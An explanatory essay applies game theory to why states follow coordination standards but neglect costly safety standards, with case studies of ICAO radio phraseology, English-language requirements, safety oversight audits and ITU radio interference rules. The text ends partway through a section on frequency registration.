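# Why states follow coordination standards and often neglect costly safety standards, and which incentives an AI safety standard would face

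## Two kinds of rule and the incentives behind them

International technical standards are common rules that governments adopt for activities that cross borders. They cover, for example, which frequencies a radio station may use, what a pilot says to a control tower, and how a shipyard builds an oil tanker. Permanent bodies for such rules date from the nineteenth century. Thompson and Snidal's *International organization* lists the International Telegraphic Union of 1865 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures of 1875 among the early ones. No higher government can force states to follow these rules, yet states follow some almost without exception and neglect others that they also signed. Governments and companies are now discussing safety standards for artificial intelligence. Whether states would follow them depends largely on what they would have to give up to do so.

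Air traffic controllers use the phrase "line up and wait" to tell a pilot to move the aircraft onto the runway and stop there until separately cleared for take-off. Other words would work just as well if every controller and crew gave them the same meaning. A country whose controllers used a phrase of their own would endanger the aircraft in its airspace, including those of its own airlines, and would gain nothing in return.

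The incentives for reporting a disease outbreak are different. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on diseases that cross borders, require a government that finds a dangerous new outbreak on its territory to notify the World Health Organization. Notification gives other countries days to prepare their hospitals and airports. The reporting country may get help, but it may also lose tourists and export orders within the week. It benefits when other countries report honestly, but their honesty doesn't reduce its own losses from reporting.

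The phrase is a coordination standard, a rule that parties want to follow once enough others do, because deviating from it hurts them. The outbreak report is a costly safety standard, a rule whose cost falls on the party that complies, while much of the benefit goes to others.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces both situations to small tables. In each table below two countries, A and B, choose at the same time. A's result comes first in each cell, B's second, and a higher number is better. In a coordination game all that counts is to match:

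| | B uses phrase 1 | B uses phrase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses phrase 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses phrase 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Which one they reach isn't determined by the payoffs, but can depend on custom, a committee's decision or who moves first. If A's crews already know phrase 1 and B's know phrase 2, the payoffs in the matching cells become 2, 1 and 1, 2. The countries now have a reason to disagree, perhaps bitterly, about which phrase to use, but each still prefers the other's phrase to a mismatch.

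The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a prosecutor offers each of two bank robbers freedom in exchange for a confession, if the other stays silent. Two confessions bring two convictions with early parole, and two silences bring token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing whatever the other does, and so both confess and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. With countries in place of robbers, and ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

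| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by complying. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* ranks the outcomes in this order for a citizen deciding whether to contribute to national defence. The citizen most prefers to be protected while others pay. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' compliance without complying oneself. Within a country, the tax office prevents this by making citizens pay, but states have no equivalent authority above them.

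Swap two ranks, so that each country likes joint compliance better than getting away with defection, and the result is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name, stag hunt, comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare each alone. Country A wants to comply if B complies and to defect if B defects. There are again two equilibria, but this time both countries agree that mutual compliance is better. Caution can still keep them from it, because complying risks the worst result and defecting guarantees at least a 2. A country that has no wish to cheat may therefore defect because it doubts the other will comply. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list scientific measurement standards under "Stag-Hunt/Coordination", and climate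 protection and the suppression of piracy under the prisoner's dilemma.

The choice of remedy depends partly on which game the states are playing. Good information about the other side's intentions can be enough to bring about cooperation in an assurance game, but it doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a country gains by defecting even when it is certain the other will comply.

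### Ten countries

This example of a costly safety standard uses ten countries, because two are too few to show how the number of players matters. A country that complies loses 5, but its compliance gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all ten comply, each receives 20, loses 5 and ends with 15. If only one defects, it receives 18 from the others' compliance and loses nothing. However many others comply, a country gains 3 by defecting, while the other nine lose 2 each, or 18 together. If all ten defect for this reason, each ends with 0.

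Under a coordination standard with the same numbers, a country that switches loses 5 and gains 2 for each *other* country that uses the standard. A country that keeps its own practice neither loses nor gains anything.

| Other countries already complying | Costly rule: comply | Costly rule: defect | Coordination rule: switch | Coordination rule: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
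| 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 0 |

Under the costly rule, defecting yields 3 more than complying in every row. Under the coordination rule, defecting yields more only until three countries have switched to the standard. At that tipping point, complying becomes the better choice for every other country. When all ten comply, each gets 13, and a country that left would lose 18 in benefits to save at most 5. Such a rule is self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by breaking it while the others keep it, so it needs no outside penalty.

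A coordination standard can fail to start even though no country would leave it once it was running. The first country to switch loses 5 while it is alone, and the first three lose 1 each until a fourth joins them. If four countries switch on the same day, no country has to bear these early losses.

The two rules differ most in what an outsider gets. A country benefits from a standard radio phrase only if it uses it, whereas a country that hides its own outbreaks can still read everyone else's reports. A costly rule can therefore acquire a tipping point if compliers find a way to penalize defectors. Suppose that each complying country closes its market to defectors' goods, that each closed market lowers a defector's payoff by 1, and that closing it does not reduce the complier's own payoff, which is a generous assumption. With three others complying, compliance and defection both yield 3.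 With four, compliance yields 5 and defection 4, and the gap widens with each additional complier. A market-access condition, which admits goods, ships, aircraft or services only if they or their home state meet a standard, can have this effect.

### Coordination and collaboration

The political scientist Arthur Stein brought this distinction into the study of international agreements. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, began from the sceptic's premises that states look after themselves and that no authority stands over them. He argued that such states would want to give up deciding alone in two situations. In a "dilemma of common interests", of which the prisoner's dilemma is the classic case, separate decisions lead to an outcome that all the parties would exchange for another. In a "dilemma of common aversions", the parties may disagree about what they want most, but they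 all want to avoid a particular outcome, such as a collision. States resolve the first kind of dilemma through what Stein called collaboration and the second through coordination.

Stein's examples of collaboration, repeated in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), include the SALT nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among producers, and attempts to stop overfishing. He also included the trade regime that governments tried to build after 1945, with the tariff wars of the 1930s in mind. In each case, a party gains by cheating while the others comply. The agreement therefore has to define cheating and give each party a way to detect it quickly. Stein pointed to the coffee agreement's elaborate system for monitoring its members.

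Stein's examples of coordination were the side of the road on which people drive, the common railway gauge of Western Europe, the sharing of radio frequencies and a language rule of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. He described the rule as requiring every flight control centre to have enough English speakers on duty to handle pilots who do not know the local language. A Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to controllers in Madrid, and a French pilot who never leaves French airspace can manage with French. English is needed only when the pilot and the controllers share no other language. Stein thought such arrangements needed no policing, since "any actor that departs from it hurts only itself". States sometimes break them openly and accept some harm to themselves in order to push others towards a different standard, but breaking them secretly would be pointless.

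Stein called an agreement self-enforcing only if defecting itself causes the defector an immediate loss. The economist Lester Telser used the term more broadly, for any agreement in which a cheat could expect to lose later through the reactions of others. Under Telser's definition, an arms treaty that survives on the threat of retaliation and the costly rule enforced by closing markets are both self-enforcing, as driving on the right is. Stein's definition is more useful because it excludes both the treaty and the costly rule, which depend on someone to carry out the retaliation or close the markets.

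Stein thought that states in an assurance game hardly need a regime, by which he meant an arrangement for deciding jointly. Once each knows what the other prefers, both will choose the outcome they like best. He cited the extradition of criminals. From the early nineteenth century, states passed their own laws on whom they would hand over. Some accepted a promise of reciprocity, but others insisted on a treaty because they feared that politics in the partner country would get in the way. Stein wrote that such a treaty supplies reassurance "and nothing more". This view may be too optimistic where the worst outcome is very bad, because a state needs a great deal of reassurance to run that risk.

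An issue can also change from one kind to the other over time. By the time of Stein's article, the radio bands had filled up and many new states wanted room on them. For a country with no usable frequency, staying off the air was the worst outcome. It might prefer to broadcast on an occupied frequency and cause interference, hoping that the other broadcaster would give up. Changes in knowledge can have a similar effect. National quarantine rules varied enormously in the middle of the nineteenth century. Stein's explanation was that there was not yet an agreed account of how diseases spread, so governments were free to pursue political ends in the name of health.

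Three years after Stein's article, Duncan Snidal reached a parallel conclusion in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). He objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as *the* problem of cooperation, and compared it with the coordination game while varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power among them. The two games differed in how much formal organisation an arrangement needs, how stable it is and how easily it adapts. Adapting can be hard in a coordination game because whatever keeps all ten countries on a good standard will also keep them on an outdated one. Snidal meant the coordination model to supplement the older one, and later applied both to standards. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, traced some standards to ordinary externalities, where one party's activity harms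 others, as with pollution. These have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Other standards address network externalities, where a practice becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and these have the structure of a coordination game.

### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

One objection to classifying treaties as either coordination games or prisoner's dilemmas is that most involve both. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that there are nearly always many ways to write an arms, trade or environmental treaty, and that the parties disagree about which is best. They have to settle that before anyone can comply. Almost every agreement therefore starts with a bargaining problem, which resembles a coordination game with unequal prizes, and most then run into an enforcement problem, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

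Fearon had a further complaint. The theory gives no guidance on how to assign preferences to states, so most of the work goes on in the argument over which numbers belong in the table, before any theory begins. He also thought that two-by-two tables hide what bargaining is like. It takes time, with offers and counteroffers, and each side can bluff about the least it would accept. (Who wins when the prizes are unequal is a question of power, according to Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*.)

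The two phases also affect each other. Theorists of cooperation had argued that states can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, because each can answer a defection with one of its own. For example, a state whose spy satellites are shot down can shoot down the other side's. In the ten-country example, if the other nine would abandon the costly rule for ever after a single defection, a defector gets 18 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 15 every year. If a country values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's, steady compliance is worth 15/(1 − *d*) to it. That is at least 18 whenever *d* is one sixth or more, so even a very short-sighted government would comply.

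That bar is suspiciously low. The nine could carry on without the defector and still have 13 each a year, which they would have to give up to carry out the threat, and the defector knows it. Stein doubted the argument from repetition for a different reason. He argued that states cannot count on meeting forever, and that the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation keeps them from cooperating. Fearon accepted that a long future helps enforcement, but found that it can also delay agreement. If a deal will last for decades, its terms are worth fighting over, and states may hold out for better ones. Snidal had noticed that repetition might make states care more about the terms of a coordination standard, but he expected the standard's stability to outweigh this.

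Fearon is right about whole regimes, so the distinction between coordination and costly rules is useful only for judging single duties in the enforcement phase, once bargaining is over. He allowed that a few agreements, including air traffic control guidelines, may be largely self-enforcing once they exist. The test for each duty is whether a state would gain by quietly breaking it while the others kept it. The answer can differ between two articles of the same treaty. The same aviation agency sets both the words that controllers use and the safety oversight that governments owe their airlines, but a government can save money only by skimping on the oversight.

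Even Stein's language rule splits into two parts under this test. Choosing English as the common fallback is coordination. Keeping an English speaker on duty in every control centre on every night shift costs wages, and a government that leaves a shift uncovered saves money while foreign crews carry much of the risk. Sorting by duty also partly answers Fearon's complaint about preferences, because it is possible to find out who pays for a night shift, but probably not what a state wants from international aviation.

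### Keeping a rule and reaching its aim

Whether states comply with a rule is a separate question from whether the rule achieves its purpose. In *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) measured a regime's strength by how far states obey it, especially when obeying conflicts with their short-term interests. They treated whether regimes independently influence what states do as a separate question, and complained that little research had addressed it.

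Following a coordination standard achieves most of its purpose. If every control tower and flight crew uses the same phrase, they understand one another, though the phrase can still be badly chosen. Compliance with a costly standard can more easily fail to achieve its purpose. A government can report an outbreak on time and the disease can spread anyway. States can also comply perfectly with a rule because it requires very little of them. A rule's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, therefore matters to the dispute over why states comply at all. The UN climate convention of 1992 has brought governments together every year and produced several further accords, yet Keohane (2016) judged that it had so far had "little real impact on emissions".

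A treaty can fail even when all its members comply, if most countries stay outside. Suppose the ten countries can each choose whether to join a treaty on the costly rule, and the members do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members would do nothing, because compliance by either would bring the pair 4 at a cost of 5. With three members, each one's compliance brings the group 6 at a cost of 5, so all three comply and each nets 1. None of them wants to leave, since the other two would then stop complying and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 6 outside and would net only 3 inside. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies this kind of reasoning from environmental treaties to infectious disease, calls a coalition "internally stable" when no member has an incentive to leave. The coalition gives countries a reason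 to join and stay by doing more when one joins and less when one leaves.

Every member of that treaty keeps every promise in it, yet the ten countries together collect 45 out of an available 150. Barrett (1998) concluded that international cooperation in general is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders rather than the difficulty of making signatories comply.

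## Aviation: radio phrases, English tests and safety inspections under one treaty

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, has 193 members, so hardly any country can free-ride by staying outside it, though members can still neglect their duties. The treaty is a useful comparison because one agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets rules for the same governments that demand very different amounts of money and effort. A government can change a radio phrase by sending a notice to its controllers. Teaching pilots and controllers enough English to handle an emergency takes years of lessons. Safety oversight, which means licensing, inspecting and if necessary grounding one's own airlines, takes a permanent staff of inspectors and a willingness to hurt a national company. If belonging to the treaty were enough to make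 states comply, they would perform all these duties about equally well.

### Standards, procedures and differences

In Article 37, the members promise to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, adopts the common rules. If safe or regular international flight depends on everyone applying a rule, the Council makes it a standard, which members must follow. If applying the rule is only desirable, it becomes a recommended practice, which members need only try to follow. Procedures cover operating details, including much of what controllers and pilots say to each other.

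Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds it "impracticable to comply in all respects" or thinks a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference at once, but it needs nobody's consent. In a letter to its members, ICAO (2024) described standards as having "conditional binding force", because they bind a state only to the extent that it has not notified a difference.

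This arrangement suits a coordination standard. Stein thought breaking such a rule in secret was pointless, and a country that uses an unusual radio phrase wants arriving crews to know about it. A country that cannot inspect its airlines properly has less reason to say so, because other governments might then refuse its aircraft.

Many states have lacked an effective system for identifying and reporting their departures from the standards, though the share has fallen. It was more than 70 per cent in audits that ICAO reviewed before its 2013 Assembly, according to its *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019). ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report* puts the share at 50 per cent in the audits of 2016 to 2018 and a little over 45 per cent in those of 2019 to 2021. By the end of 2024, more than 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal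 Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

Besides notifying ICAO, states are expected to publish their significant differences from its standards in the national handbook that foreign crews consult. In the same audits, 80 per cent of states still had trouble identifying and publishing these differences. The auditors' explanation is that someone has to compare each national rule with each ICAO amendment, the ICAO texts can be hard to interpret, and the agencies involved often lack qualified people. A state therefore has to spend money even to disclose that it doesn't follow a rule, and some governments may also prefer not to disclose it.

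### Radio phrases

Some governments gain from jamming satellite navigation, but none gains from confusing the pilots who listen to its controllers. By this reasoning, every country should have adopted ICAO's standard radio phrases long ago.

The United States was slow to adopt ICAO's wording. Its controllers said "position and hold" to tell a pilot to enter the runway and wait there, while ICAO's phrase was "line up and wait". ICAO also had a similar-sounding instruction, "taxi to holding position", which meant stopping short of the runway. North American crews who heard it sometimes took it as permission to enter the runway, where another aircraft might be about to land. In *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study*, a report for the airlines' trade association IATA, Said (2011) identified this clash as the most common phraseology problem for pilots.

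The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, recommended ICAO's wording in July 2000. American controllers adopted it on 30 September 2010, under the Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Line Up and Wait (LUAW) Operations* (2010). Before that, the agency had a panel of specialists assess the risks of changing the wording.

The ten-country example counts every country equally, but most of the crews that an American controller talks to are American, and they already understood the old phrase. Matching the rest of the world therefore brought a modest gain in each tower, while switching meant retraining everyone and accepting some confusion during the changeover. This helps to explain how a free improvement could take ten years. Snidal's point that a group of countries can get stuck on an outdated standard probably also applies to a single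 country with a very large network of its own.

The FAA order that contains the new phrase also regulates staffing. For example, during the day a tower may let more than one aircraft at a time wait on the same runway only if another controller is there to assist or monitor the one in charge. A tower manager would save a salary by ignoring this staffing rule, but would save nothing by ignoring the new phrase.

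A change that ICAO itself made caused confusion about height limits. Aircraft leave and approach busy airports along published routes that have height limits at particular points. If a route has a limit of 6,000 feet and the controller clears the crew to climb to 10,000, the crew needs to know whether the limit still applies. ICAO issued new procedures and phrases for such cases in November 2007. IATA's *Phraseology Conflict* (2015) describes how countries put them into effect inconsistently, and pilots and controllers began to act on their own assumptions. One controller in Said's survey wrote that a clearance to a new altitude cancelled the limits. Another expected crews to observe them, and complained that nearly 90 per cent of crews read the clearance back as "unrestricted".

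Everyone involved would have accepted either meaning, as long as everyone else used it too. The harm came from switching between the two conventions at different speeds, and IATA was still collecting complaints from 1,082 pilots more than seven years after the change. A coordination standard may not need enforcement, but it does need someone to get everyone to switch on the same day.

Said's figures on everyday speech also cast doubt on the idea that such a rule enforces itself. Of the 2,070 pilots who answered, 44 per cent encountered non-standard phrases at least once per flight, and another 38 per cent about once in ten flights. Of the 568 controllers, 52 per cent encountered them at least daily. Only 1 per cent of the pilots reported every such event to their company, and 42 per cent never reported any.

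These numbers are not a world average. Respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Europe and North America supplied 62 per cent of the pilots and 85 per cent of the controllers, and a Russian translation intended to widen the sample drew only 143 replies. Pilots named North America most often as the region where they heard non-standard speech, but many of them fly there frequently. The answers also combine harmless slang with ambiguous clearances.

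Even with those limits, the survey shows that standard phrases adopted by governments still depend on individuals to use them, which a two-country table leaves out. A hurried controller saves a few seconds by using a local expression with a crew who will understand it, but this creates a risk for the next crew on the frequency, who may not. The duty costs the state almost nothing but is slightly inconvenient for the speaker, which may be why adoption by governments is a poor guide to what pilots hear.

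### English tests

Standard phrases don't cover unexpected events, which crews must explain in ordinary language. Barrette-Sabourin (2008), in *ICAO language proficiency requirements*, named poor English as a key contributing factor in a 1996 mid-air collision that killed 349 people. She managed ICAO's response, a set of language requirements adopted in March 2003 and in effect from 5 March 2008. Pilots and controllers in international operations must reach Level 4 on a six-level scale in the language they use on the radio, which includes being able to handle an unexpected turn in a conversation.

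The English requirement is less one-sided than many duties, because a country benefits when its own crews can understand foreign controllers. But the country pays for all the lessons and tests, while every foreign aircraft near its pilots and controllers shares the benefit. States had five years' notice, yet in May 2008, just after the deadline, only 44 of the 190 member states had told ICAO that they complied. Another 86 had filed at least part of a plan to comply, and the other 60 had done neither.

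Under Articles 39 and 40 of the convention, a pilot whose licence falls short of the international standard may fly abroad only with the permission of the country he or she enters. In September 2007, before the deadline, the members' Assembly urged them not to apply this penalty but to keep admitting, until March 2011, pilots from states that missed the deadline, provided that those states posted a plan. It also urged them to let their airlines keep flying into airspace where the controllers had not yet qualified.

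They had little choice, because with three quarters of the members not reporting compliance, strict enforcement would have stopped much of the world's air traffic, including the enforcers' own flights. In the ten-country example, closing markets to defectors made compliance worthwhile only once four other countries were complying. Too few countries were complying with the language rule to reach that threshold, so the threat of strict enforcement was useless against 146 laggards, though it would have worked against one.

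The extension brought few more states into compliance. By July 2010 the number reporting compliance had risen only from 44 to 54, while 106 promised to comply by March 2011 and 42 had supplied neither a plan nor a statement. *Speak Up* (Werfelman, 2011) lists the reasons governments gave. China said its older pilots knew little basic English and asked for three more years. Nepal had found three people qualified to teach basic aviation English. Russia had tested 88 per cent of the nearly 5,500 controllers it had cleared to work in English, and 41 per cent of those tested, about 2,000 people, had reached Level 4.

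Cuba did better than Russia. About 99 per cent of its 309 pilots and 247 controllers had passed the English test, though its government described the effort as a significant investment for the national economy. Cuba had modest means but fewer than 600 people to teach, whereas Russia had thousands and had not yet succeeded. The total cost seems to have mattered as well as the country's ability to pay.

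In October 2010 the Assembly refused to move the deadline again but asked members to take "a flexible approach" towards states that were making progress. It removed that clause in 2013, and ICAO then told governments in a letter, *Assembly Resolution A38-8* (2014), that they could stop sending in plans. ICAO's stated reason was that states had made significant progress, which falls short of full compliance. Since then it has checked compliance through its general safety audits.

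States can also comply formally without ensuring that their pilots speak English well enough. Each government decides which language tests to accept, and the testing industry had no regulator. After reports of substandard tests, ICAO began to endorse good ones, but test providers did not have to take part. A government struggling to meet the deadline could accept a lenient examiner, and other countries would not know until one of its pilots had an emergency.

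The rule allows some of what pilots complain about. Controllers may speak either English or the language normally used at their station, as long as English is available on request. In Said's survey, pilots complained most often that controllers and local crews spoke the local language, so foreign crews on the same frequency could not follow what other aircraft were doing. One pilot described being pushed back from a gate at Paris Charles de Gaulle when the controller cancelled the clearance in French and let the neighbouring aircraft go instead. Neither pilot understood the cancellation. They avoided a collision because one of them noticed that both aircraft were moving and told the tug crew to stop. Requiring everyone on the frequency to speak English would prevent such cases, but it would inconvenience local crews, and much of the benefit would go to visitors.

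Stein's language rule differs from a pure coordination standard because keeping an English speaker on every night shift costs money. The audits also reflect this cost. Only 39 per cent of states ensure that their rescue coordination centres, which organise searches for missing aircraft, have trained staff with good English on duty around the clock.

### Safety oversight

Safety oversight costs a government money every year and sometimes causes a political fight. The government must pay its inspectors enough to keep them from leaving for the airlines. When they find a serious fault, the government may have to ground aircraft belonging to a company that it owns or that employs many of its voters. Its own citizens get part of the benefit, and foreign passengers and the countries under the flight path get the rest without paying for it.

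ICAO has audited this work since 1999. Its auditors go through a list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each one satisfactory or not. The resulting score, called effective implementation, is simple to compute:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 600 applicable questions and 450 satisfactory answers scores 75 per cent. The world average for 2025 was 69 per cent, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, a summary of the report that the agency published in July 2026. ICAO (2022) told its Assembly that the average had risen from about 62 per cent in 2014 to 68.18 per cent at the end of 2021, so most of the improvement came before 2022. The average for the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent in the audit report, but 67.71 per cent in the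 figure ICAO gave its Assembly.

The average conceals a pattern. The audit report breaks the score down into the eight parts of an oversight system:

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Responsible authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualifications and training of technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
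| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States do best at passing laws, which costs little, and worst at getting known faults fixed, where they have barely improved in ten years. About 40 per cent have no working procedure for fining, restricting or suspending an airline that fails to correct deficiencies in time. States have improved a lot on staff qualifications, even though trained people are expensive, but they earn points there partly by setting minimum qualifications and keeping training records. Some 45 per cent of states still cannot ensure they attract and keep enough qualified people, partly because the industry pays more.

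Accident investigation scores lowest of the subjects that ICAO audits, at about 56 per cent. Only 44 per cent of states have an independent investigating authority, and fewer than a quarter have a proper training programme for investigators. Fewer than half have effective procedures for publishing a final report within a year, and some national authorities decide not to release reports at all. States have little incentive to investigate honestly, because an investigation may find fault with the national airline or the ministry that supervises it, while its lessons help every operator of the same type of aircraft worldwide.

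A high audit score does not guarantee safe flying. The auditors noticed that governments often copy the audit questions into their instructions for air traffic services inspectors instead of explaining what to check. The headline score also weights every question equally, so a missing form can count as much as a missing inspection, although ICAO now calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

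Accident statistics can't establish whether oversight works, because fatal accidents are so rare. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from 10 to 4, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, and 260 of the 2025 deaths came from a single crash. To assess oversight, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the preceding 25 years. The actual number is well below that projection, but better aircraft would also have produced a gap, and ICAO lists technology among the causes.

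### Refusing certificates and banning airlines

An average of 69 per cent is higher than the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Part of the reason is that governments care about their own passengers. Another is Article 33 of the treaty, which requires members to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a state lets its requirements fall below those standards, other states no longer have to recognise its certificates and licences, and may keep its aircraft out. The convention therefore makes market access conditional on minimum standards, even though it also lets states opt out of standards by sending a letter.

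For a long time, governments found it hard to refuse a foreign certificate. They had to find out for themselves how well the other country inspected its airlines, and then defend the refusal to an offended partner. ICAO's audits made the first step easier, because each state can read the full confidential reports on the others. The public sees only what the audited state chooses to release, which AeroSafety World (2008) found could be anything from a one-page chart to the complete report.

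ICAO also announces a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an operator keep operating below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk. Three such concerns were open at the end of 2021, affecting seven states: Bhutan, Eritrea and five Eastern Caribbean countries that share an oversight authority. But ICAO cannot force a state to admit its auditors. Governments postponed ten audit activities between 2022 and 2024, and six members had never had an audit.

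Individual governments impose the penalties. Airlines usually fly between two countries under a bilateral air services agreement, and many of these agreements now contain a safety clause. This clause typically lets either country ask for consultations about the other's safety oversight and, if the faults remain, suspend or restrict the rights of the other's airlines.

Since 1992 the United States has rated the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly there or want to. If the FAA puts a country in its lower category, that country's airlines can keep their existing American services but cannot add new ones. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies.

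Such penalties usually have their own free-rider problem, because the country that punishes a defector bears the burden while everybody benefits. The ten-country example avoided this by assuming that a country could close its market without losing anything. That assumption is close to true in aviation. A government that bans an unsafe airline loses some flights and starts a quarrel, but it protects its own residents and spares its own airlines a competitor. It would often want the ban even without a treaty. Because the ban also helps its airlines, others may suspect that its real purpose is to protect them from competition.

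Governments do respond to pressure from foreign regulators. In January 2014, when India faced a downgrade of its FAA safety rating, its cabinet approved posts for additional inspectors. The FAA lowered the rating later that month anyway and restored it in April 2015. The European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the first of them in 2009 and lifted the ban on the last ones in 2018. India is the stronger evidence that pressure works, because its government found the money while it faced the downgrade. Indonesia had suffered two fatal airliner crashes in the months before its ban and would have had reason to reform without EU pressure.

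The audit scores give some indirect evidence on whether recognition of certificates drives compliance. If it does, states should score well on the two matters that Article 33 covers, the airworthiness of aircraft and the licensing of personnel. The average scores for 2024 fit this only partly. Airworthiness ranked highest of the eight subjects, at 82.5 per cent, but licensing came third at 74.5, behind legislation at 78.8. Article 33 does not cover legislation, but laws cost little to pass. Accident investigation, which the article also leaves out, came last at 56.1.

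ICAO suggests that part of the gap also reflects when its audits began. It started auditing airworthiness and licensing in 1999 but added accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes only in 2005. The later start doesn't explain why accident investigation gained only 2.6 points between 2014 and 2024, while air navigation services gained 9.5 and aerodromes 6.3. The comparison is still rough because the subjects differ in difficulty as well as in incentives, and many states say they lack the money and people for investigations.

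Audits that carry no penalty seem to have a weaker effect. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years. Scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. The mean gain was just under 5 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its programme works, but scores fell in more than two out of five cases, and the comparison included no unaudited states.

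Bans mainly put pressure on governments whose airlines fly to Europe or the United States, or hope to, and that care about those routes. A country with only domestic and regional carriers has little to lose. In Western and Central Africa, the average score for resolving safety issues was about 36 per cent in 2024, against 70 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region, though poverty would produce such a gap even if every government faced the same threat of a ban. The threat of losing market access does even less to encourage accident investigation. A foreign regulator can refuse an aircraft whose certificate it distrusts, but it has little reason to refuse a sound aircraft because the airline's home country never published the report on its last crash.

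## Radio spectrum: mutual interference, unequal shares and deliberate jamming

A government can't block foreign radio signals at its border as it can foreign aircraft, so if a transmitter in another country drowns out its stations, it has to persuade that country's government to act. The Radio Regulations, a treaty that dates from 1906, set the rules for such interference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, administers the treaty for 194 members. Jakhu, in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, judged in 2010 that states had largely followed the rules, although nobody could punish violations. In recent years, however, some governments have jammed satellite navigation enough to disrupt flights in neighbouring countries.

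### Two stations on one frequency

A radio receiver picks up the sum of all the waves that arrive on its chosen frequency, whoever sent them. According to a US Navy report of 1899, quoted in *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025), the signals between two stations become "confused and unintelligible" when a third station within range transmits.

Suppose two stations of equal power stand 300 km apart, and a listener needs the wanted signal to be 400 times as strong as the other. That ratio is plausible for AM broadcasting. If power falls with the square of distance, as it does in open space, the listener must be 20 times closer to the wanted station than to the other one. Each station can then serve listeners only up to about 14 km away in the direction of the other station, however far it would reach alone.

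If station B doubles its power, its reach grows to about 20 km and A's shrinks to 10 km. If A then doubles its power too, both reach 14 km again but have larger electricity bills. This contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It ends if B moves to a free frequency, because each station then gets its full range and would lose most of its audience by joining the other's frequency. An agreed plan of who uses which frequency is therefore self-enforcing.

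Interference harms both stations only if each one's signal reaches the other's listeners. A strong transmitter near a border can ruin reception on the far side while its own listeners, who live close to it, notice nothing. Several of Italy's neighbours have complained of such interference from Italian FM stations that Italy never coordinated with them. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) show that most of the affected countries saw no progress, even after the ITU had written to the Italian foreign ministry. Italy would have to silence or weaken local stations for the benefit of listeners abroad, so complying is a burden for it, although other states follow the same rule gladly.

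### Registering a frequency

A government that wants to use a frequency starts with the Table of Frequency Allocations, which lists the kinds of service allowed in each band. Some services are primary in a band and others secondary. A government operating a secondary station must not let it disturb primary stations and cannot claim protection from them. According to ITU's *Harmful Interference (Terrestrial Services)* (2020), a government may also depart from the table, but only if its station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and the government claims no protection from them.

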